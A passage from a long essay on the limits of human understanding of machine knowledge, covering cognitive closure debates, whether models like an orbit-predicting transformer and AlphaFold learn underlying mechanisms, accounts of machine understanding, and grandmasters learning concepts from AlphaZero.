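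The theorem shows that a fact can take impractically long to prove for someone who has the wrong starting assumptions. A machine with better ones might prove it in a few lines. This supports a limit in practice for people who keep their old assumptions, but it is also a reason for hope, because a new idea can shorten an explanation by more than any increase in reading speed can make up for. In the example, we only had to add the assumption that system A is consistent. The theorem would support a limit in principle only if there were assumptions that people could never grasp, and it does not establish whether there are any. People would still need a reason to accept a machine's extra assumptions, and the machine could not always prove them from the ones people already hold.

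The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can calculate its outcome with much less work than it takes to run the process. His examples start with a row of white cells containing a single black one. The colour of each cell in each later row depends on three cells in the row above.

In the pattern called Rule 90, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells above-left and above-right of it is black. We can find the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row without working out the 999,999 rows before it. The pattern is symmetrical, so the cells above-left and above-right of the middle always match, and the middle cell is white in every row after the first.

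In Rule 30, a cell is black if the cell above-left is black and the other two above it are white, or if the cell above-left is white and at least one of the other two is black. The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no visible pattern. Nobody knows how to find its millionth colour without, in effect, working through the rows above. Wolfram suspects that there is no other way, and in 2019 he offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle the question. Rule 30 is the standard example of irreducibility, but that it is irreducible is still a conjecture, although mathematicians have proved that some other computations can't be shortened much.

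An irreducible process limits prediction for everybody. A superintelligence could run Rule 30 faster than we can, but it couldn't skip rows either. We understand the rule completely and still can't predict its results without running it, whereas the Babylonians could forecast an eclipse without knowing what caused it. The best explanation of why the millionth cell is black may be a list of everything that happened in the rows above it. In that case, no short explanation would exist for any mind, so a machine couldn't have one that we fail to grasp.

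### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. A general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that people are universal in a similar way, as *universal explainers*. They create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and he sees no limit to what they can explain this way. He concludes that an alien or a machine could differ from us only in speed and memory, and we can extend both with pencils, libraries and computers.

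He also argues against partial limits. Suppose we could explain only what lies inside some region. Whatever lies outside would presumably affect the inside, so we couldn't really explain the inside either. This proves less than he wants, because engineers explained how steam engines work long before anyone knew about quarks, and their explanation would still have been right if quarks had turned out to be incomprehensible.

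Different versions of Deutsch's claim need different support. DYEL's glossary entry *Universal explainers* gives a weak version, that any human mind could in principle understand whatever any other human mind can. This may well be true, but it doesn't bear on machines. Fourmilab's review of the book gives a much stronger version, that people can in principle explain everything, either by persisting or by building the tools to do it. The tools may include "our own intellectually transcendent descendents". If our descendants count as our tools, it is no longer clear that we are the ones who understand.

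The step from universal computation to universal understanding is the weakest part of the argument. A person could in principle calculate a language model's output by hand. For a model as large as Centaur, with 70 billion weights, each word takes roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications. At one per second, without sleep, she would finish the first word after about 4,400 years. Even if she lived long enough to carry out every step correctly, she would still have no idea why the model produced that word. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by describing a man who follows rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

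Deutsch himself doesn't think a general-purpose computer is enough to create explanations, since a laptop is one and he denies that ordinary software creates them. So people's ability to explain things must depend on the program their brains run, not just on being able to run any program. Nobody, including Deutsch, can write that program down, and until somebody can, nobody can prove what it can explain. A computer can also switch programs, whereas we can't replace the way we form concepts just because a problem calls for a different one. If I simulated a machine's mind with pencil and paper, any understanding would arguably belong to the simulated mind and not to me.

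His better evidence is that people with much the same brains as Stone Age hunters have come to understand bacteria, black holes and the rules of chess, and it is hard to name a phenomenon that scientists have studied for a long time without learning anything about it. This record makes universality a reasonable bet, but we would also expect a long run of successes if people had so far mostly worked on things they could understand. McGinn (2014) makes this point in *Mysterianism Revisited*, where he describes science as the name we give to what lies within our cognitive scope.

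### An explanation that takes a thousand lifetimes

Even if Deutsch is right that only speed and memory separate us from other minds, the difference could be very large. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for fifty years gets through about 2.2 billion words. A machine might explain a disease in an account a thousand times that long, which no person could finish even if every sentence were clear.

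This account could be an explanation, since it could contain the answers to what-if questions about the disease. But no person could understand it in the sense of holding enough of it in mind to answer a new question. A doctor who typed her question into a search program and got the right answer from page nine billion would be relying on the account without understanding it, as a sailor relies on a tide table. Deutsch can say that she could understand it in principle, but that won't help her, because doing so would take a thousand lifetimes.

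A thousand readers could divide the account between them. Mathematicians did something like this with the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the possible finite symmetries. About a hundred of them wrote the proof over several decades, in more than 10,000 pages. This worked because they could state the result of each part in a few lines, so others could use it without reading its proof. Sharing the work also had a drawback. In the early 1980s they announced that the proof was finished, but one part had a large gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004, with more than a thousand additional pages.

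So the length of an account matters less than whether it breaks into parts that people can summarise. If every page of the account of the disease depended on the details of every other page, a thousand readers would understand it no better than one. Marr's problems without a short theory might be like this. People could follow each step, but in practice they could not understand the whole, even with more readers and more time.

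### Having a theory without finding it intuitive

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argue that McGinn confuses two ways of failing to understand. We are *representationally closed* to something if we could never produce a true theory of it. We are *psychologically closed* to a theory if we could never grasp it intuitively. McGinn claims that we are representationally closed to the link between brain and mind. But in their view, his evidence is mostly about how it feels to think about the link, such as the sense that nothing could possibly explain it.

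*The end of science?* (2020), which they wrote with Taner Edis, illustrates the difference with the tesseract, a cube in four dimensions. A cube in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners. Each corner has $n$ edges, and each edge joins two corners, so there are $n2^{n-1}$ edges. A tesseract therefore has 16 corners and 32 edges. Mathematicians can work out as many such facts as they like, although probably none of them can picture a tesseract the way they picture a cube. Quantum mechanics is a more important case. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, but Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it.

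A physicist who can work out what would happen if somebody changed an experiment largely understands quantum mechanics, however strange she finds it. Unlike the doctor with the search program, she can handle new questions herself. Intuition also improves with practice. Boudry and colleagues note that experts in quantum mechanics often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why, and that the ideas of a moving earth and invisible germs once seemed just as absurd.

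Vlerick and Boudry are right that being baffled by a problem is poor evidence that the human mind is closed to it. It is less clear that they have answered McGinn, who also argued that neither introspection nor inference from observation could supply the concept we need. Anyone who disagrees has to show which of those steps is wrong. Vlerick and Boudry have shown that his argument doesn't establish that the mind is closed, but they acknowledge in a footnote that they have not shown it is open to everything.

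In their reply, Vlerick and Boudry also allow that scientists might one day have an accurate theory that nobody can grasp. A highly accurate neural network comes close to this already. If such a network counts as a representation, anybody who owns it has "access" to whatever it predicts. Representational closure then becomes very rare, but only because access requires so little. Vlerick and Boudry set a higher standard for understanding, which requires a connected web of representations about a subject, but they would still have to say whether that web can be inside a machine.

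Boudry and colleagues' most general objection is that McGinn and Chomsky consider a single brain with no help, when scientists use writing, mathematics, instruments and one another. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans, who had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, because people invented the tools to do it. This is a good reason not to infer a limit from the brain alone. But people use tools like writing and algebra to think. An AI system is also a tool, and if it does all the explaining, its owner hasn't gained any understanding.

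### Whether anyone could find the limit from inside

Daniel Dennett objected that McGinn had tried to find the mind's limits without looking at what scientists were learning about it. In his 1991 review of McGinn's book, which Vlerick and Boudry quote, he suggested that anyone making claims about our outer limits should "at least take a peek" at the concepts that new technology has made available. He later added, in a passage that Boudry and colleagues quote, that framing a question you claim we will never answer starts the inquiry that may prove you wrong.

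Dennett also thought McGinn's comparison with animals was misleading. A monkey can't understand the theory of electrons, but it doesn't wonder about electrons either. We can ask how the brain produces consciousness, which at least suggests that we are in a better position than the monkey. Dennett also argued that if people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, as Chomsky and Fodor believe, they should be able to understand the ones that best state the answer. McGinn's paper already contains a partial reply. A young child can ask a question without being able to follow the answer, and the creature that can't think of molecules can still wonder why gases behave as they do. In reply to the argument about sentences, someone may understand the grammar of every line in a physics paper without having the concepts.

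McGinn also seems to need the knowledge he says we can't have. Boudry and colleagues point out that to know that people will never understand consciousness, he would have to know what consciousness is like, how human minds work, and why the two don't fit. He would also have to rule out every tool that people might ever invent. Erhan Demircioğlu, in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, accepts that the problem could have a natural solution that we can't find, but argues that McGinn's reasons for thinking we can't find it count against his claim that it exists.

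A limit can sometimes be proved from inside without paradox, though. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. He didn't have to try every construction because he knew exactly what the two tools can do. To prove a similar result about people, somebody would need an equally exact account of how we form concepts. According to *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem*, measuring our "cognitive space from within" would at least let us stop working on the problems outside it. McGinn later sketched such an account, in which people understand things only by breaking them into simple elements and finding laws for how these combine. Boudry and colleagues consider it speculative and remote from current research on the mind. Wantzel's theorem also applies only as long as the tools stay the same, since anyone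 who makes two marks on the ruler can divide any angle into three equal parts.

People may also learn of a limit indirectly, by comparing themselves with somebody who doesn't have it. A man who can't tell red from green may learn this, without knowing what red looks like, when his friends all sort a pile of socks the same way and he can't see how they do it. Until recently people had no other mind to compare themselves with in science. A machine that understood things we don't could be the first, so AI might supply evidence for closure that McGinn could not get by reflection.

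### What would count as evidence

The sock test is harder to apply to a machine. A correct result that nobody can follow might come from a superior concept, a very long calculation or a huge store of remembered cases, and an outside observer can't tell which.

Suppose a machine had a theory of schizophrenia that kept correctly predicting the effects of new treatments. To test whether people could understand the theory, researchers could have the machine teach it both to people and to machines of a different design. Suppose that after decades of trying, people still couldn't use it to answer a single new what-if question. If the other machines could predict the effects of further treatments after a short course, the theory would not be just a long list of cases. If the same teacher had successfully taught people other subjects in courses of the same length, bad teaching would not explain their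 failure. It would then be reasonable to conclude that people lacked the ability to form some concept the theory required. Researchers would have to count what the other machines had already learned as part of the course, because a one-line message between physicists may depend on ten years of study.

If there were a limit in practice, people would understand any part of the theory they studied but never enough of it at once, and the best machines would keep failing to shorten it. Boudry and colleagues expect that if science does reach a limit, progress will slow gradually rather than stop suddenly, with each advance taking more effort than the last. Researchers could look for this by measuring how long experts take to grasp new results, and whether better concepts later reduce that time. Studies of chess and Go players who learn from superhuman programs have begun to provide such measurements,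 and the AI-generated proofs of 2026 may provide more.

Evidence against a limit on human understanding would come from people mastering something that others had given good reasons to think they couldn't. But both sides can explain away almost any single case. If scientists announced a theory of consciousness that everybody found satisfying, McGinn could say it must be the wrong theory, as he does about the existing ones. If people failed to understand a machine's theory for a century, Deutsch could say they needed another century. McGinn would open his view to refutation if he said in advance what a correct theory would let scientists do, such as predict which brain injuries abolish a particular experience. Deutsch would do the same if he said how long people could fail, with good teachers and tools, before he would change his mind.

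## Whether accurate prediction shows that a model has found the mechanism

We need to know whether a model has learned anything more than a way to predict before we ask whether people could understand what it has learned. Some researchers take very accurate predictions as a sign that a model captures the mechanism behind the data, because they find it hard to see how else it could predict so well. Others reply that a long enough table of past results can also be very accurate.

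Planetary motion is a good test because astronomers could predict it before they could explain it. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. This let astronomers work out where Mars would be but didn't explain why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also covers comets, tides and falling objects.

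### One orbit, two laws

A perfect recording of an orbit may not reveal the law behind it. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare Newton's law, under which the pull weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like law, under which it grows in proportion to distance. They choose units in which both laws give a pull of 1 at distance 1. A planet that starts at distance 1, moving sideways at speed 1, then follows the same circle at the same speed under either law, so a longer recording doesn't help tell the laws apart.

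A different experiment, releasing the planet from rest at distance 2, can distinguish the two laws. The initial pull is 1/4 under Newton's law and 2 under the other. After 0.4 units of time, the distances are 1.98 and 1.84. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.1, an observer who saw one release would pick the wrong law about one time in four. Averaging the measurements from 12 releases would reduce that error rate to below 1%.

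*World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how a scene or system will change, similarly warns that learning to predict the next step is not generally enough to identify causes. But sometimes the data do distinguish the right law from a wrong one. Spring-like forces produce elliptical orbits, as gravity does, but with the sun at the centre instead of at a focus, so a collection of elongated orbits is enough to rule them out. A network trained on such orbits may still not learn the right law.

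### The orbit experiment

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and turned each system into a sequence of positions. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position.

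The model predicted planets' positions very accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

The team then *fine-tuned* the transformer, which means that they continued its training on a new task. It now had to give the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its path. By Newton's law, the strength of this force is

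$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star and $r$ is the distance between them. The team first gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression* to its predictions, a method that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different laws. One of them multiplied a complicated expression built from sines of the distance by $r/(1+m_2r)$. This fraction grows with distance and shrinks as the star gets heavier, the reverse of Newton's law in both respects. Another law was

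$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

It doesn't mention distance at all, and neither do two of the others.

As a control, the team used a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on these estimates recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so it is unlikely that the search itself caused the strange laws. Those laws show that the transformer's predictions did not follow one simple law. They don't show that it was calculating cosines of masses, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers.

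It is almost impossible to tell a planet's mass from its path, because a heavy planet and a light one fall towards a star in the same way, even though the force on the heavy one is greater. To make the task fairer, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test system in the training data, so the transformer only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the recovered law, $F \propto m_1/e^r$, was still wrong.

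### What a model assumes when it has little data

The force task is one case of a more general test. A few examples never determine how to treat a new case, so every learning method has to favour some ways of generalising from them over others. This tendency is called its *inductive bias*. Vafa and colleagues reason that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics would favour rules based on masses, relative positions and velocities, which make up the *state* of a solar system.

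The board game Othello makes the procedure easier to follow. Its state is the arrangement of discs on the board, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The team gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled sequences of moves. They did this 100 times with new labels, and used the models' predictions for other sequences to calculate two scores:

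$$\text{respects state: } \Pr(\text{same prediction}\mid\text{same board})$$

$$\text{distinguishes state: } \Pr(\text{different predictions}\mid\text{different boards})$$

Both measures are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games proposed legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the two measures. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

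The trained transformer was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves, which makes sense because it was originally trained only to predict the next move. But when the team fine-tuned both transformers to predict which player had more discs, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. A poor score on the general test therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing about the state.

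For the orbits, the team used 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the solar system's state. The transformer often gave similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in similar states.

### Objections to the experiment

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it might destroy the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. They froze its weights and fitted a linear equation that estimated the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear equation fitted directly to the positions reached only 0.45, so much of the accuracy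 of the 0.91 estimates came from the network's processing.

They blame the narrow data used for fine-tuning, in which the star always had the same mass. The network could fit these data even if it lost information about speed and distance. This reasonably explains the failure on our own solar system, which has only one star. It explains the result of the larger test less well, because Vafa and colleagues took that test's systems from simulations with stars of many masses.

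Finding the force inside a network also doesn't show that the network uses it to predict orbits. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered was only partly Newton's. It contained $1/r^2$, but this was added to a leftover term instead of multiplied by the masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, the networks predicted badly, and the linear method found almost no trace of the gas's energy in their activity. After full fine-tuning, the correlation with the true energy was 0.71, presumably because the network had learned the energy during the test. Vafa and colleagues could reply that they wanted to know how a model extends to new tasks, and that people normally adapt models by fine-tuning them. Both teams may be right, since the force could be present inside the transformer even though the transformer fails to use it on new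 tasks.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the transformer's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, which started out random. Neighbouring bins therefore had no more in common at first than distant ones, and even after training the transformer had only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and added noise to them during training, which made long predictions more stable.

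They then varied how many past positions the transformer could see. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newtonian motion is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t) + \mathbf{a}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms on the right continue the last step in a straight line, and the third adds the acceleration $\mathbf{a}$ due to gravity. A transformer given only two positions can't fit an ellipse through them, so it has to compute the acceleration. In that case, a linear equation could recover the force from the network's activity almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.999$, where 1 is perfect). With 100 positions, the fit was worse (about 0.9), but the dimensions of the ellipse could be recovered almost perfectly. The network was then closer to Kepler's approach, which describes the shape of the orbit, than to Newton's, which calculates the force.

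This is good evidence that a transformer can learn something like the mechanism. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. The Keplerian network predicted orbits better, so anyone choosing between the networks by score, as developers usually do, would have kept the wrong one. Their data were also simpler because every star had the same mass. If masses vary, two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star pulls on it.

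The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling Vafa's transformer a "foundation model", a term normally used for large models with many uses. Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one a planet's path and ten true force values, without saying that the values were forces, and most of the results were poor. But they tested only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

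Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested larger models on a different problem. They adapted six video generators to show how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one:

$$T \approx T_0\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{16}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the largest angle of the swing in radians and $T_0$ is the period of a very small one. A swing of 60 degrees takes about 7% longer than one of 10 degrees. This effect accounted for less than 1% of the squared movement in the training videos, yet five of the six models reproduced it when the team released the lamp without any shaking.

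They did so only after seeing two seconds of the lamp swinging. Given a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, one of the five models left it hanging in the air, and only one swung it correctly in most attempts. So a model that has learned the law may still fail a test because it can't work out the state. This is less likely to explain the failure of Vafa's transformer, which received the whole path. Li and colleagues also count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the model.

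### AlphaFold and protein folding

In the orbit experiment, researchers could compare the transformer with a law they already knew. It is harder to say what a complete account of protein folding would look like, and Marr suspected that folding had no short theory. Physicists know the forces between atoms but rarely have the computing power to simulate a protein in water for long enough to watch it fold.

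Every two years, the CASP contest asks teams to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The score is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to their measured positions, averaged over four definitions of "close". *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

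But the final shape is only where folding ends. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 links in a chain can take three positions, there are

$$3^{100} \approx 5 \times 10^{47}$$

possible shapes. A protein that tried ten trillion a second would need about $10^{27}$ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. An account of folding has to explain the route they take, and why some get stuck or clump together on the way.

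AlphaFold 2 also relies on evidence that plays no part in folding. It compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so changes that occur together suggest which parts of the protein are in contact. Like the reading on Woodward's barometer, this pattern helps predict the result but doesn't cause it. Deleting the mouse version of a protein from a database might change AlphaFold's prediction for the human version, but the human protein would fold as before.

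In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), Carlos Outeiral and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold 2 and similar programs had also learned the route by which proteins fold. They compared the programs' intermediate shapes with experimental evidence on folding. The programs contained some information about the route, but predicted it less well than a trivial method based on features such as chain length.

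AlphaFold might still have learned which shapes are stable. Physicists describe this with an *energy function*, which gives each shape a number. Proteins tend to settle into shapes with low energy, and for two shapes A and B,

$$\frac{\text{share of molecules in A}}{\text{share of molecules in B}} = e^{-(E_A-E_B)/kT}$$

where $kT$ depends on the temperature and is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole in a warm room. A shape whose energy is 1.4 kilocalories per mole lower should therefore be about ten times as common.

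James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov (2022) argue that AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximate energy function and uses related proteins mainly to find a good starting point for its search. When they gave AlphaFold candidate shapes of varying accuracy instead of related proteins, its confidence scores ranked the candidates by accuracy as well as the best methods available.

Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) came to a less favourable conclusion by studying proteins that switch between two shapes. They generated more than 280,000 predictions with versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3, and found both shapes for 35% of the proteins that were probably in the training data, but for only one of seven proteins outside it. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores also failed to separate low-energy shapes from high-energy ones. An energy function should both rank candidates well and predict how a particular molecule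 divides its time between two shapes. A model that had learned what typical proteins look like could do the first without the second, so these findings conflict less than they seem to.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models that predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein. In one test, they took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced the amino acids around the binding site with glycine, which has almost nothing to hold ATP with. In another version, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the space. The models still tended to put ATP in its usual place, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

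In Woodward's terms, the models predict well until somebody intervenes on the chemistry that makes their predictions true. Their design may partly excuse the failures, since they have to put the molecule somewhere and learned from a database of successful attachments. The expectation that binding would fail also rests on chemical principles, not on measurements of the altered proteins. But a drug designer often needs to know whether a molecule will bind at all, and predictions with overlapping atoms are wrong in any case.

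Some newer models train on evidence about energy as well as shape. BioEmu, which Sarah Lewis and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2025, learned from shapes predicted by AlphaFold, a very large set of physical simulations, and measurements of stability. Its energy differences are typically within about 1 kilocalorie per mole of the correct values, but an error of that size can still change the ratio between two shapes by a factor of five. Boltz-2, released the same year, predicts how strongly a molecule binds nearly as well as slow physical simulations do, according to its developers. Both models should answer more what-if questions than AlphaFold 2. But BioEmu's success depends partly on simulations in which people had specified the forces, so it is weak evidence that a network would discover those forces from shapes alone.

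### Whether a machine can itself understand

Even if a model passed all these tests, people could disagree about whether it understood planets or proteins. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, separates two main accounts of understanding. On a *model-based* account, understanding depends on what is inside a system, such as a representation of how distance affects gravity, while on an *ability-based* account it depends on what the system can do. Either account can also require that the system have a certain history, such as having acquired its ability through the right kind of contact with the subject, or that it have conscious experience.

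One example compares two programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP has a table of measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION calculates $d = \frac{1}{2}gt^2$ but ignores air resistance, so it gets only 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the test score has to prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who cares about internal structure can prefer EQUATION. A supporter of the ability-based account could also prefer EQUATION by asking different questions, such as how far an object falls on the moon. Because $g$ is about a sixth as large there, changing one number in EQUATION gives a good answer, but LOOK-UP would need a new table.

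Some of the dispute over the orbit transformer comes from this difference. Internò and colleagues looked for a representation of the force inside the model, while Vafa and colleagues tested it on a new task. Neither result would settle the matter for someone who thinks understanding requires experience.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, combines elements of both accounts. He says that a system has *systematic understanding* of a property if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, if stable principles connect that model to what it represents, and if the system uses the model to predict reliably. He counts a regularity as real if it helps to predict the data and can be described more briefly than by listing them, so memorising every case doesn't count.

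Freeborn thinks that deep networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is *fractured*. Their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject, and they rely on many fragments that each work locally instead of a few general principles. The orbit transformer fits this description well. But Freeborn intends the standard to be low. The Babylonian rule for eclipses is much shorter than a list of them and predicts new ones, so a machine that used it might have a little systematic understanding of eclipses without representing what causes them. Freeborn does not claim that meeting his criteria is enough for causal explanation.

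*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn et al., 2022) describes three roles a machine can play in science. It can be a *computational microscope* that shows scientists things they couldn't otherwise observe, or a *resource of inspiration* that produces surprising ideas for them to develop. In both roles, people do the understanding. In the third role, an *agent of understanding*, the machine reaches a new insight itself and can pass it on. Krenn and colleagues found no example of this as of 2022.

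AlphaFold is mostly a microscope in this scheme. Krenn and colleagues propose a test for recognising an agent, in which a machine teaches a scientific theory to a student and a referee questions both of them. The machine counts as understanding the theory if the referee can't tell its explanations from those of a good human teacher. A language model might pass with a familiar theory by repeating textbooks, so the test would be more convincing with a theory nobody has written about.

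In 2024, Kristian Barman, Henk de Regt and colleagues proposed a benchmark in which people and machines would answer the same questions. Its three levels are recalling information, putting it together into an explanation, and working out what would happen if circumstances changed. The last level is close to Woodward's test, but it has the same weakness as the teaching test, because a language model may have read the answers to well-known what-if questions. A model that can answer questions about a law may also fail to apply it to data. The general-purpose models that Vafa and colleagues tried could all have stated Newton's law, but they mostly failed to apply it to numbers that nobody had labelled as forces.

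Suppose a machine held a correct explanation that no person had grasped. In one sense this would close the gap, since the machine could use the explanation to answer new questions. Chen and colleagues also allow for distributed systems, so one might say that the scientists and the machine understand the subject together. Mathematicians already share the classification of finite simple groups in this way, but each part of that proof had a human author who could defend it. None of the scientists who relied on the machine's explanation could defend any part of it, and they would need the machine for every new question.

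They would also find it hard to establish that the machine had an explanation rather than a very large table. They could ask it what-if questions and check the answers by experiment, but each correct answer would be another accurate prediction. Looking inside the machine might give better evidence, as it did for the network that adds by rotation. But Nanda's team recognised that network's method only because they knew the trigonometry. Anyone who recognised the machine's explanation would have to understand at least its outline, so the explanation would no longer exist only in the machine.

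## Whether people can learn what superhuman systems know

Chess and Go are good for testing whether people can learn from a machine what no person knows. Programs play both games better than any human, and researchers can measure how well people play before and after studying with the programs.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still identify many human concepts in its network's internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked instead for concepts that people did not already have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

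### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Before AlphaZero moves, it looks ahead along many possible continuations. The team compared the continuation it chose with ones it rejected, and recorded the activity of the network's units at each step. They then searched for a direction $v$ in this activity, meaning a list of weights with one for each unit, that scored the chosen continuation at least as high throughout:

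$$v\cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activity at step $t$ of the chosen continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activity at the same step of a rejected one. The team also wanted $v$ to rely on as few units as possible. In a network with only three units, the activity might be (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for the chosen continuation and (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) for the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 0.9 and 0.4, so the first unit alone may represent the idea behind the choice. For plans that work by preventing something, the team reversed the inequality.

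The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to win about 61% of the points in a match between them.

Many directions found this way are useless because they repeat familiar ideas or fit only a single position. The team checked whether each concept could help another network. They collected positions that fitted the concept and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. When the concept was useful, the student improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

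To test for novelty, the team then tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in the network's activity during AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of patterns in its activity during human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both filters. But the novelty test only compares games, so a concept could pass if grandmasters knew the idea but rarely played it.

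### Teaching four grandmasters

All four grandmasters held or had held a world championship title. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
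|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues report the last gain as 6 points, which would be right for a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The team reports that the average gain was statistically significant. A cruder test, which counts only rises and falls, is less conclusive, because even if nobody had learned anything and the new puzzles were no easier, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The team calls the study a proof of concept, which seems right because it had only four players.

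The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The team also trained the student networks on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied unrelated examples before the final test. The players may simply have learned to expect strange answers and look for strange moves. The team acknowledges this possibility but thinks it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time.

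The grandmasters also had to learn from positions alone, because the method produces no description of a concept in words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The purpose of the detour becomes clear only later in AlphaZero's main line, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

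This explains the move by Woodward's standard, because it shows what would have happened if the pawn had not moved. But it explains only one position. The team concedes that it is hard to say what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The player who studied the concept still improved from zero to two out of four, so people may be able to use a concept that nobody can yet put into words.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

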